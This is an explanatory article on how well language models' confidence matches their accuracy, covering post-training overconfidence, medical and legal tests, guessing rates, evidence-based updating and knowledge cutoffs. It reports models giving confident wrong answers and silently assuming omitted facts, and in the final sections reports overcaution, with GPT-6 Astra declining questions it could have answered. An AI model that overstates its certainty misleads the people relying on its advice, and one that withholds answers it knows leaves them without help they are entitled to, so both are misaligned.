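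The base models had an average ECE of 0.06. The post-trained versions had 0.19 with the same plain prompt and 0.22 with the chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. Most of the increase therefore came from post-training rather than the template. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points over the same steps, even though calibration worsened. The increase in ECE varied widely between models. Between the base model and the post-trained model with the chat template, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the small Gemma 3 4B.

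Müller, Popovič and colleagues (*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, 2026) found that many post-trained models put nearly all the probability on one option, whatever the question. They call this polarization. Rescaling can often correct ordinary overconfidence but not polarization, because a polarized model has almost the same confidence in every answer.

Polarization doesn't seem inevitable, since Mistral's post-trained models largely avoided it. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early and showed the same polarization. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options as they reasoned, and their calibration was about as good as that of the base models or better. These differences between developers suggest that training details matter, but developers don't publish them, so Müller and colleagues couldn't test which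 ones matter.

The most likely cause of this overconfidence is the reward used in training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite research showing that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, often give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are correct. Training on those scores would directly teach a model to be overconfident. An experiment by Damani and colleagues fits this explanation, since they kept the training method the same and improved calibration by adding a Brier score to the reward.

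### The way of asking matters as much

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked their six models about each of the four options separately. They measured the probability of the word "true" when the model had to say whether an option was correct, and they asked for a percentage and for a rating from "very low" to "very high". Averaging their MMLU results over the six models gives these values for ECE:

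| How confidence was measured | Base models | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the four options | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Rating in words | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |

Post-training raises ECE by 0.16 to 0.22 in every row. Asking for a stated percentage instead of using the probability of "true" raises it by about 0.3 in both columns, so the way of asking mattered more than the training in this experiment. The ECEs in the lower rows are far worse than a user would normally see, because three of the four options were always wrong, and a model that said 90% to every option would get an ECE of 0.65.

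The same team then tested whether a model assigns higher confidence to an answer when it appears as the model's own. They kept the question and answer fixed and placed the answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for ratings in words. GPT-5.2, the one closed model they tried, showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. One might expect the opposite from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, which would have raised confidence in the user's answers.

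The finding suggests a simple remedy, which is copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking for confidence there. On MMLU this lowered the average ECE by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the measure. Some of that gain comes from the design, because three in four answers were wrong and anything that lowered confidence across the board would have looked like an improvement. On three further question sets, including an open-ended version of MMLU, the average gain was 0.06 to 0.18. Even so, software that asks for confidence in the same conversation is probably getting an inflated figure.

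Calibration is harder still for long answers. In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues applied four measures of confidence to the same 685,000 responses to science and maths questions. Average response length ranged from 286 to 2,403 tokens across question sets. One measure multiplies the confidence values for each token, so on answers this long it was close to zero whether or not the answer was right. Another, the probability assigned to "true", was close to 1 for many models regardless of correctness. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and, in the post-trained models without reasoning, was unrelated to accuracy.

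Only agreement among ten sampled answers was well calibrated. Müller and colleagues saw no sign that models often repeated the same mistake across samples. However, they used multiple-choice and numerical problems, where it is easy to see whether two answers agree. Agreement is harder to check in advice, because someone has to decide whether two paragraphs about, say, a tenancy dispute recommend the same thing.

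Stated confidence failed in that study, but this result shouldn't be generalized to the strongest models. Müller and colleagues tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence did much better in the small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. On LifeEval, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

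Question difficulty, post-training and how the model is asked each explain a different part of the overconfidence. A post-trained model is less well calibrated than its base version on identical questions, so difficulty can't be the only cause. Models are also underconfident on easy questions, which a general push towards confidence can't explain. Changing how the same model is asked can make it look nearly calibrated or very badly calibrated. This is also the only one of the three factors that a company building on someone else's model can change, so it is worth testing first.

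### Medical, legal and financial questions

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 clinical fields. Average scores hid wide differences between fields. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model from 2025, answered 93% of questions correctly in clinical psychology but 31% in speech-language pathology, where guessing would get 25%. The other nine models did about as badly in that field.

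The most accurate model was often not the best calibrated. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B about 85%, but the Llama model was better calibrated. On questions about procedures and operations, a model trained on biomedical text was the most accurate, at 72%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination, so a hospital that chose it for its accuracy would get less warning when an answer was wrong.

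Semantic entropy was the best measure overall. It samples several answers, groups those that mean the same and calculates how spread out the answers are across the groups. For DeepSeek-R1-70B on the six more common specialties, it reached an AUROC of 0.84 and an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.66 and 0.17 for average token probability. Sampling ten answers is slow, so Testoni and Calixto also tried predicting correctness from three features of a single response: its length, the number of self-directed questions and the number of times "Wait" appears. Trained on 40% of the questions and tested on the rest, this predictor reached an AUROC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.01.

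Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models*. They collected 347,496 reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer, from six open models on medical, financial, legal, mathematical and general questions. They then trained separate, smaller models, called estimators, to predict from a trace whether its answer was right. They trained the estimators on questions from ten collections and tested them on questions from six others, so an estimator trained on one set of medical exams had to work on a different set.

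No method had both the best discrimination and the best calibration. A text classifier that read the whole trace had the highest AUROC, 0.672, and a version that also accounted for how the trace divided into steps had the lowest ECE, 0.148. Khanmohammadi and colleagues see a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration, but these two methods are weak evidence for one, because the second had an AUROC of 0.670. It matters more that even the best AUROC was low, since at 0.67 a wrong answer gets higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time. Stated confidence was worse on both measures, with an AUROC of 0.603 and an ECE of 0.279.

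Medical questions were the hardest. On the medical test set, nearly every method produced an almost flat curve, so high-confidence answers were right hardly more often than low-confidence ones. The switch to unfamiliar collections probably explains part of the gap between these results and Testoni and Calixto's, though the models and methods differ too. If so, a developer who tunes an estimator on exam questions can't assume it will work on the questions patients type. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also left out agreement among repeated answers because of the computation it requires, so their ceiling doesn't apply to the kind of measure that did best in the other two studies.

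### How often the newest models guess

The most widely quoted figures for the models people were using in autumn 2026 come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI systems. The current version of its AA-Omniscience test has 3,000 factual questions, with no answer options to choose from. The firm reports accuracy and, separately, a "hallucination rate". To calculate this rate, it takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and finds the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

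| Model | Effort setting | Guessed when it couldn't answer correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, can change the result. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4%. Rates also change quickly between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of such questions at maximum effort, and its successor GPT-6 Astra on 51%.

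The term "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Vice's *Google's Gemini 3 Flash is smart, fast, and weirdly dishonest* explained that the older Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91% but was also the most accurate model the firm had tested. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). That is so far from 51% that the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

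The share of wrong answers a user sees depends on the model's accuracy as well as this rate. A model that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 200 and declines the rest gives 118 wrong answers, so 13% of the answers a user sees are wrong. A model with the same rate that gets only 400 right gives 354 wrong answers, or 47% of those the user sees.

The hallucination rate measures abstention and doesn't take a model's stated confidence into account. Suppose a model answers every question but marks its guesses "30% sure", and 30% of those guesses are right. It is perfectly calibrated on its guesses, yet its hallucination rate is 100%. Another model could abstain on 96% of the questions it can't answer, claim complete certainty on everything else and score 4%, even though users would have no way to spot its remaining errors. A low rate is still good for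 advice, because a person who gets no answer may look elsewhere.

Nobody appears to have published a calibration test of comparable size for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the Gemini 4 models. The nearest evidence, from slightly older systems, is mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 did well on trivia, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident when its answers expressed complete certainty.

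## Does confidence follow the evidence when some is missing or new evidence arrives?

Exam questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, but people who ask for advice leave things out. Someone asking about chest pain may not mention a heart condition until the third message. The chance of a right answer changes with each message, and the model's confidence should change with it. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) calls this requirement evidence-state calibration. An evidence state is the information available to the model when it must answer or ask for more.

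The requirement combines ordinary calibration across all evidence states with sensitivity to evidence, which means that confidence changes by as much as the chance of success does. If a blood test raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 40% to 75%, confidence should rise by 35 percentage points.

A model can be calibrated without being sensitive to evidence. Suppose it diagnoses a case correctly 30% of the time from the patient's history alone and 90% of the time with test results. If its confidence is 60% in both states, it matches its accuracy on average, but it is 30 points too high before the tests and 30 points too low after them. Because the figure stays the same, a doctor relying on it would see no reason to wait for the results.

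Li and colleagues prove that the average squared error for any case splits into two parts:

Error = (average confidence − average success)² + ½ × average of (change in confidence − change in success)²

The first term is the error in the overall level. The second is the error in following the evidence, averaged over all ordered pairs of states, including each state paired with itself. In the example, the first term is zero. Two of the four pairs have a gap of 0.6 and the other two have none, so the average squared gap is 0.18 and the second term is half that, 0.09. If the model instead gave 50% before the tests and 90% after, both terms would be 0.01 and the total error would fall from 0.09 to 0.02.

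The definition is based on how often a particular model gets the case right from the facts it has, not on whether the case contains all the facts a textbook would require. The same evidence can therefore be enough for one model but not another. For example, one model may recognise a disease from the history, while another may recognise it only with the biopsy.

### Training a model to judge whether it has enough evidence

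Li and colleagues also developed a training method, SuffiCE (short for Sufficiency Confidence Estimation), which estimates the chance of success before the model answers. It has four steps:

1. Build several partial versions of each case. For clinical cases, every version includes the history, plus a different selection from the physical examination, the scans and the other tests.
2. Have the answering model attempt each version ten times. The share of right answers is that version's success rate.
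3. Show a copy of the model the same partial case and ask it to choose between "A" (answer now) and "S" (seek more information). The confidence is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and S. If A has probability 0.6 and S has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75.
4. Train the copy until this figure matches the success rate as closely as possible, using log loss. Log loss is a proper score, so the copy does best by estimating the true success rate, even though ten attempts give only a rough measure of it.

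The team tested SuffiCE on three sets of questions. MIMIC consists of real emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. MedQA has cases from the United States medical licensing exam, and the model must name the diagnosis itself. MuSiQue has questions that require several linked facts from Wikipedia. These are the results for Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot:

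| Source of confidence | MIMIC Brier | MIMIC AUROC | MedQA Brier | MedQA AUROC | MuSiQue Brier | MuSiQue AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "answer", before training | 0.219 | 0.686 | 0.223 | 0.707 | 0.184 | 0.750 |
| Stated probability | 0.131 | 0.686 | 0.162 | 0.650 | 0.174 | 0.724 |
| Probability of "answer", rescaled | 0.124 | 0.686 | 0.150 | 0.707 | 0.142 | 0.750 |
| SuffiCE | 0.105 | 0.844 | 0.141 | 0.795 | 0.134 | 0.787 |

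These Brier scores compare confidence with the success rate over ten attempts, not with a single right or wrong answer, so they are lower than standard Brier scores.

Simply rescaling the original confidence, using two fitted numbers to shift and stretch it, achieves much of the improvement in the Brier score without SuffiCE. On MIMIC, rescaling accounts for 0.095 of the total drop of 0.114. Kimi K2.6 was strongly underconfident before training, so a simple correction to the level helped a lot. SuffiCE also changed which cases get more confidence than others, which rescaling can't do, and raised the AUROC on MIMIC from 0.686 to 0.844. It raised the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success within the same case from 0.32 to 0.47, which is still far from perfect.

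Some MuSiQue questions require a chain of lookups, each of which depends on the previous answer. When a model had only the first two of three linked paragraphs, it was right 6% of the time. Before training, its confidence in these cases averaged 71%, because it rose with every relevant paragraph. After training, its confidence averaged 16% and rose only when the last paragraph arrived.

One of the MedQA cases is a two-day-old boy with a swollen abdomen who has Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, named the disease in two of ten attempts from the history alone, four of ten with an X-ray and all ten once it also had the biopsy. Its untrained confidence at these three stages was 96%, 99% and 100%, compared with 50%, 51% and 97% with SuffiCE. 50% is still much too high for a diagnosis the model gets right one time in five, but software that required 80% confidence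 would wait for the biopsy if it used SuffiCE and not if it used the untrained confidence.

Training on partial cases seems essential. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for the same number of steps on complete cases only, its Brier score on MIMIC was 0.130, compared with 0.098 for SuffiCE. The complete cases had taught the model which cases were hard, but gave it no examples of what happens when evidence is missing.

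The main limit is that SuffiCE's confidence applies to one answering model. If a hospital replaces that model, someone has to collect new answers and retrain the estimator. But the estimator can be a different model from the one that answers. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, trained on Kimi K2.6's success rates, predicted them at least as well as Kimi's own trained estimator, as measured by the Brier score. So a company could, in principle, build an estimator for a closed model from that model's graded answers, without access to its internals.

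The confidence level also depends on the training questions. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 81% of MIMIC test states but only 50% of MedQA ones. When Li and colleagues trained it on MedQA and tested it on MIMIC, it became too cautious, and its Brier score worsened from 0.124 to 0.167, although its ranking improved. A hospital would therefore need to set the level using local cases with known answers, and update those cases when guidelines change. Li and colleagues used prepared cases with the models' reasoning mode off, so nobody yet knows how well the method works in live conversations.

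### Warnings about missing details

A simpler test is to tell a model that information may be missing and see whether its confidence falls. Tahermazandarani and colleagues asked five models their 500 medical exam questions, first with no warning and then with three warnings of increasing strength. In the strongest, they told the model that the information might be insufficient for a fully certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if unsure.

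The warnings barely changed average confidence for most models. GPT-4o's average fell from 90.9% with no warning to 89.5% with the strongest one, and GPT-5's fell from 80.9% to 79.8%. GPT-5 was underconfident by one to four percentage points throughout, while the other four models were overconfident. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was right about half the time, but its average confidence never fell below 97%.

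Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that models fail to take in signals of uncertainty. But they removed nothing from the questions, and the models' accuracy hardly changed, so under evidence-state calibration, confidence should also stay the same. GPT-5's steady confidence was appropriate, and Mistral's problem was that its confidence was far too high to begin with.

The warnings reduced confident mistakes in some models. For GPT-4o mini, the share of answers that were both wrong and high-confidence fell from 24.8% to 16.2%, although average confidence fell by only four points. Many of its confidence scores were probably just above the 80% cutoff for high confidence, so a small drop moved them below it.

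### Is a missing option like a missing fact?

In the team's second test, described earlier, "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" replaced the right option. The table adds results for the other three models. Unsafe errors are wrong choices with confidence above 80%.

| Model | Abstained | Average confidence | Unsafe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
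| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 97.0% | 82.8% |

(The paper also says that Llama 3 chose a wrong option on 79.8% of questions, which can't be right if 82.8% of its answers were unsafe errors.)

Picking one of the four options at random would count as abstaining 25% of the time, so GPT-5, Mistral and Llama 3 did worse than chance. This is surprising for GPT-5, which had answered 83% of the questions correctly when the right option was there and so should often have been able to tell that none of the remaining treatments or diagnoses fitted.

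However, removing an option is a poor substitute for removing a clinical fact, because the question still describes the patient in the same detail. If a model works out that the patient needs penicillin, it has enough information even when penicillin isn't listed, so the statement "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" is false. Choosing the closest remaining drug is still a mistake, but it may come from a tendency to always pick a treatment or diagnosis rather than a failure to notice missing evidence. "None of these" would have been a fairer option. The closest real situation is a triage form that doesn't list the right diagnosis.

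A missing fact also tends to make a right answer less likely but still possible. In the Hirschsprung case, the model was still right 20% of the time without any test results. In the removal test, every medical option is wrong, so it can't show whether confidence falls by the right amount.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) looked for a common signal in models' internal activity for questions that are unanswerable because the question omits a fact, the supplied document omits it, or nobody knows the answer. In six open models, the signal carried over well between sets of questions that were unanswerable for the same reason, but the results only partly supported a single general signal. A model that detects a missing option may therefore fail to detect a missing kidney test, and vice versa.

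*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) has a better design, though it studies language puzzles. It makes each solvable puzzle unsolvable by deleting a single example, so the two versions differ only in that example. A medical version could delete a potassium level from a case, have doctors confirm that they can no longer choose a treatment, and compare the model's confidence with and without the potassium level.

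### Knowing when to abstain

Missing information doesn't always justify abstaining. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a clinical judgment is still possible, using scoring systems such as CHADS₂. This score estimates stroke risk in people with a common heart rhythm disorder and gives two points for a previous stroke and one for diabetes. Suppose a clinic treats everyone with at least two points. A patient who has had a stroke already qualifies, so a model should say so even if the patient hasn't been tested for diabetes. If a patient has only one point so far, the same missing test could determine whether they qualify, so the model should abstain.

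The broadest test of abstention is AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 of its prompts, of which 44.7% were unanswerable, and lists six reasons why a question may be unanswerable:

- It leaves out a fact that the answer depends on.
- Nobody knows the answer.
- It assumes something false.
- It asks for a subjective judgment.
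- It has several possible meanings.
- The answer has changed since the model's training.

AbstentionBench mixes these with answerable questions, so a model can't do well by abstaining every time.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) discusses the benchmark's results because people without a lawyer often don't know which facts matter. Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and that training for reasoning made abstention worse by an average of 24%, even in subjects the training covered. In another 2025 study that *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites, models silently made up values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time. For a tax question, that could mean assuming a country or tax year without telling the user. The answer is then hard to check because it may be correct for the assumed case.

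A high abstention rate doesn't by itself show that a model abstains well. A tester also needs to know how often the model would have been right on the questions it declined. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) adapted medical exam questions to test abstention. Of four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest abstained most often in all four conditions where abstention was recorded. It also had the lowest accuracy, so it had more reason to abstain.

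These findings come mostly from older or smaller models. The Artificial Analysis results showed that the leading models of autumn 2026 differ widely in how often they guess, but those questions test facts that a model may not know. A model could be good at declining obscure trivia questions and still fail to ask a patient what other medicines they take.

### How far should one finding move a probability?

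Bayes' rule gives how much confidence should change when new evidence arrives. Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. Among 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and 90 of them test positive. Of the other 900, 81 test positive. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from 10% to 90/(90 + 81), or about 53%.

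The calculation is shorter with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

New odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the result if the patient has the disease divided by its probability if they don't. Here it is 0.90/0.09, or 10. The odds of disease rise from 1/9 to 10/9, which is again a probability of 53%. If a second, equally accurate test with independent errors is also positive, the odds rise to 100/9, or 92%. A model that jumps to 92% after one positive test has raised its confidence as much as two such tests would justify.

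*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) measured such overreactions with a benchmark called EDB-Bio. Each item is a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model reads up to 16 findings from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. In the tests of updating, it states a probability before seeing any findings and again after each one is added. The correct answer comes from a real experiment that the model doesn't see.

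This tests a model's confidence in a hypothesis rather than in its own answer, but an adviser needs both. Half the hypotheses are true, so always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The models' final probabilities did worse than that, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.288. Both models could still tell true hypotheses from false ones to some extent, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. The main problem was that their probabilities were too low.

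The benchmark's design may explain some of that problem. In the original data on drugs and genes, only about 9% of measurements showed a significant effect, but Igoe and colleagues selected cases to make the split even. Giving most such hypotheses a low probability would be right in an ordinary laboratory but too pessimistic on this benchmark. Claude Opus 5 did beat the constant guess on genetic associations, where the source catalogue lists mostly positive results, with a score of 0.202. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

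To separate a model's starting point from its response to evidence, Igoe and colleagues measured each change in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the Bayes factor. A factor of 10 is 10 decibans, and two independent findings of 10 decibans add up to 20. They compared the size of the models' changes with the differences in the true odds. A slope of 1 means the changes are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too large.

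Every model had a slope below 1. An untrained Qwen3 model without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its changes in probability were about eight times too large when measured in decibans. If a finding should move a probability from 50% to 56%, a change eight times as large would move it to about 85%. Ibis0, a version of Qwen3 that the team trained with a reward based on the Brier score, had a slope of 0.89. The slopes for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were between those two values.

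Random variation exaggerates the problem, because a model's answer can move from 60% to 65% even if the new finding had no effect. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since another version of Ibis0 calculates its probability without any randomness and its slope was still only 0.41. That version also had the best Brier score, 0.177, so a model's final probabilities can be good even when the updates leading to them are the wrong size.

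Models also need to recognise which findings matter. Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes and too little to direct measurements of the gene in question. A similar mistake in medicine would be to rely on a drug's overall safety record when the patient's notes describe their own reaction to it.

A model that needs more evidence must also choose which evidence to get. Igoe and colleagues hid the results of 16 experiments and let models pick which to reveal. They measured the gain in bits, where one bit takes a 50% probability to certainty. The best model that chose directly gained 0.062 bits from its first pick, compared with 0.023 for a random pick. Software that calculated each experiment's expected gain from Ibis0's probabilities gained 0.155 bits. But they also used Ibis0 to measure every method's gain, which may have favoured the software.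 The software was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the probability given to the correct conclusion.

### When order changes the answer

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't matter, because multiplying the odds by 10 and then by 2 gives the same result as multiplying by 2 and then by 10. A patient who mentions a fever before a rash should get the same diagnosis as one who mentions the rash first, unless the order itself is a clue.

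Dixon (July 2026) reported in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that layout alone can shift a model's probabilities. He gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini 24 scenarios with known correct probabilities, running each scenario twice. When he reworded the prompt, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% and 100% of trials, respectively. When he put the evidence before the definitions of the possible answers, those figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%. He moved the evidence as a block rather than shuffling individual findings, so the result is more about prompt design than the order in which facts arrive. The scenarios were few, and none were medical.

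The order of questions can also affect a model's estimates. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and a Claude model for the quantities in a Bayesian calculation: the probability before the evidence, the probability after it, and how likely the evidence was in each case. Asking how likely the evidence was first, instead of last, substantially changed both models' estimates.

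*When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave six models two biomedical documents that disagreed, one of them correct. Swapping the documents' order changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, and all six models were more accurate when the correct document came first. This matters for any system that retrieves documents, since an outdated guideline may appear above the current one.

*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) shuffled the early findings in diagnostic cases, which changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes. Some of these changes arose because a model stopped and gave a diagnosis before seeing all the shuffled findings. When a model saw them all, the final outcome still differed in 6.2% to 20.6% of cases, excluding one small model that usually stopped early. The models' stated probabilities just after those findings were nearly the same in either order, so checking the probabilities alone would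 have missed much of the disagreement.

Some of the effect of the order of facts can be legitimate. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), rearranging the same facts in 100 clinical cases moved the diagnostic score by 9.3 points in one comparison and 26.0 in another. The score seems to cover the whole sequence of facts, not just the final diagnosis, so a model would score higher just by getting the most useful facts early. This is a reason to ask good questions first, but it doesn't mean the model reasons inconsistently.

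EDB-Bio gives the most reassuring result for strong models. Igoe and colleagues placed one persuasive finding at different positions among nine neutral ones. Moving it to the front changed GPT-5.6 Sol's probability by an amount indistinguishable from zero. For Claude Opus 5, the change was 0.27 decibans, or less than two percentage points for a probability near 50%. For Qwen3, it was 0.69 decibans without reasoning and 0.20 with it.

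These results don't settle how strong models handle conflicting evidence, because all the other findings in that test were neutral. A developer can check this by giving a system the same findings in several orders. If the diagnosis changes, at least one answer is wrong, and the system should not give any of them with high confidence.

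## Do models know where their knowledge ends?

A model without a search tool can warn users that a rule may have changed only if it recognises that a question goes beyond the end of its knowledge. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The EU had adopted that level as a limit in February 2024, two months after the model's declared cutoff. The model relied on older, less protective US limits and did not warn that its information might be out of date.

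### Why a declared cutoff is a poor guide

Early work on this problem studied text in general rather than advice. In *Mind the Gap: Assessing Temporal Generalization in Neural Language Models*, Lazaridou and colleagues (2021) pointed out that standard tests didn't check how well models handle text written after their training period, even though models are used on such text in practice.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that even the end of the training period is hard to determine. They compared versions of the same documents from successive months and found the month whose versions a model predicted best. This "effective cutoff" could differ a lot from the cutoff the model's developer declared, because recent crawls of the web contain many old copies of pages and the software used to remove duplicates misses some of them. A crawl from 2023 might therefore hold more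 copies of a rule as it stood in 2019 than of its current version.

Models can also give old answers even when they have seen newer ones. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small open models with a cutoff around 2023 on 18 recurring facts, each phrased in three ways. Some answers had once been correct but were already out of date at the cutoff.

Later stages of training can instead add knowledge from after the stated cutoff. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra but also discloses that some of the training data date from as late as 6 August (Li, Wan and colleagues, *FinCutBench*, 2026). A model can therefore know about a few events after its cutoff while missing many from before it.

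### Measuring the cutoff from outside

LLMLagBench estimates a model's cutoff from its answers to 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven a week. The team chose questions by hand, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm called PELT puts the scores in date order and looks for points where the average suddenly changes. It adds a split only if this improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty, so it doesn't react to every run of bad answers.

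| Model | Declared cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

(The paper's text gives November 2023 for Grok-4's own answer.)

All three models gave a cutoff date earlier than their last measured drop, by eight months for Claude Sonnet 4 and two years for GPT-OSS-120B, so asking a model for its cutoff is a bad way to find it. The developer's cutoff date was close to the last drop for Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but ten months too late for GPT-OSS-120B.

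Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's earlier drop, in February 2023, may mark the end of its first stage of training. That is doubtful, because their results show a first drop in the second half of that month for eleven models from nine developers. It seems more likely that the questions became harder at that point, or that many developers relied on the same web crawl.

FinCutBench gives the same questions to older models to check whether later questions are harder. It has 200 multiple-choice questions about Chinese and US finance for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Between the first and last four months of the main test window, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50 percentage points. On the same questions, the average accuracy of four Qwen2.5 models, which came out before any of the events covered, fell by only 4 points. Harder questions therefore explain little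 of GPT-6 Astra's drop.

Li, Wan and colleagues define a model's boundary as the first month in which its accuracy reaches its final low level. The boundary matched the declared cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It came two months after the declared cutoff for GPT-6 Astra and four months after for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A match offers limited reassurance, because it means that the model's knowledge has already run out by the declared date. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its declared cutoff of June 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 37.0% of questions about January 2025 and 27.2% of those about February, its declared cutoff month. Guessing would get 25%. Many of the questions are obscure, such as which day a share index had its lowest close, so knowledge of major policy changes may extend later. Claude Haiku 5.5's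 boundary was March 2026 for market movements and August 2026 for economic data and policy, although the August date is less certain because it falls at the end of the test period.

The measured cutoff also depends on the kind of fact. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated US facts, mostly monthly economic figures and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance on facts from after mid-2021. LLMLagBench puts the same model's last drop in September 2023, and the model's declared cutoff is December 2023. Newspapers write far more about a shooting than about one month's exchange rate, which probably explains most of the difference. A test of how current a model is on benefit rates should therefore use questions about benefit rates.

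### Abstaining after the cutoff

LLMLagBench also records how often models decline to answer. After the last drop, the rate ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt told every model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. Users rarely give such instructions, so models probably decline less often in ordinary use.

Grok-4 refused selectively, declining 6.5% of questions about events before its first drop and 77% of those about events after its last. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate reached 95%, but it also declined 29% of questions about events before February 2023. GPT-OSS-120B's rate rose only from 6% to 32%, so it still answered about two-thirds of the questions about events it had little or no knowledge of.

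Qian and colleagues asked models to choose an answer and, at the same time, say whether they knew it or were guessing. GPT-5 said it was guessing on practically all of the 231 facts after its measured boundary. But it also said so for 46% of the facts before the boundary, and it answered 75% of those correctly, when chance was about 27%. More than two-thirds of its "guessing" responses were about these older facts, so they didn't reliably show that a fact was too recent or that the answer was wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

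GPT-6 Astra is even more overcautious than GPT-5. On FinCutBench questions from January to September 2026, it chose "I don't know" 96.4% of the time when it had that option, and 98.4% of the answers it did give were correct. When it had to pick an answer, it was right 53.8% of the time. Assuming it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, it could answer about 38% of them, but it answered fewer than 4% when it was allowed to abstain. GPT-5.6 Terra abstained on fewer questions (64%), but only 52% of the answers it gave were correct.

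GPT-6 Astra was more cautious here than in the Artificial Analysis test, where it guessed on 51% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The two tests differ in their questions, instructions and effort settings, so a developer can't assume that a model that abstains on one kind of question will also abstain on another.

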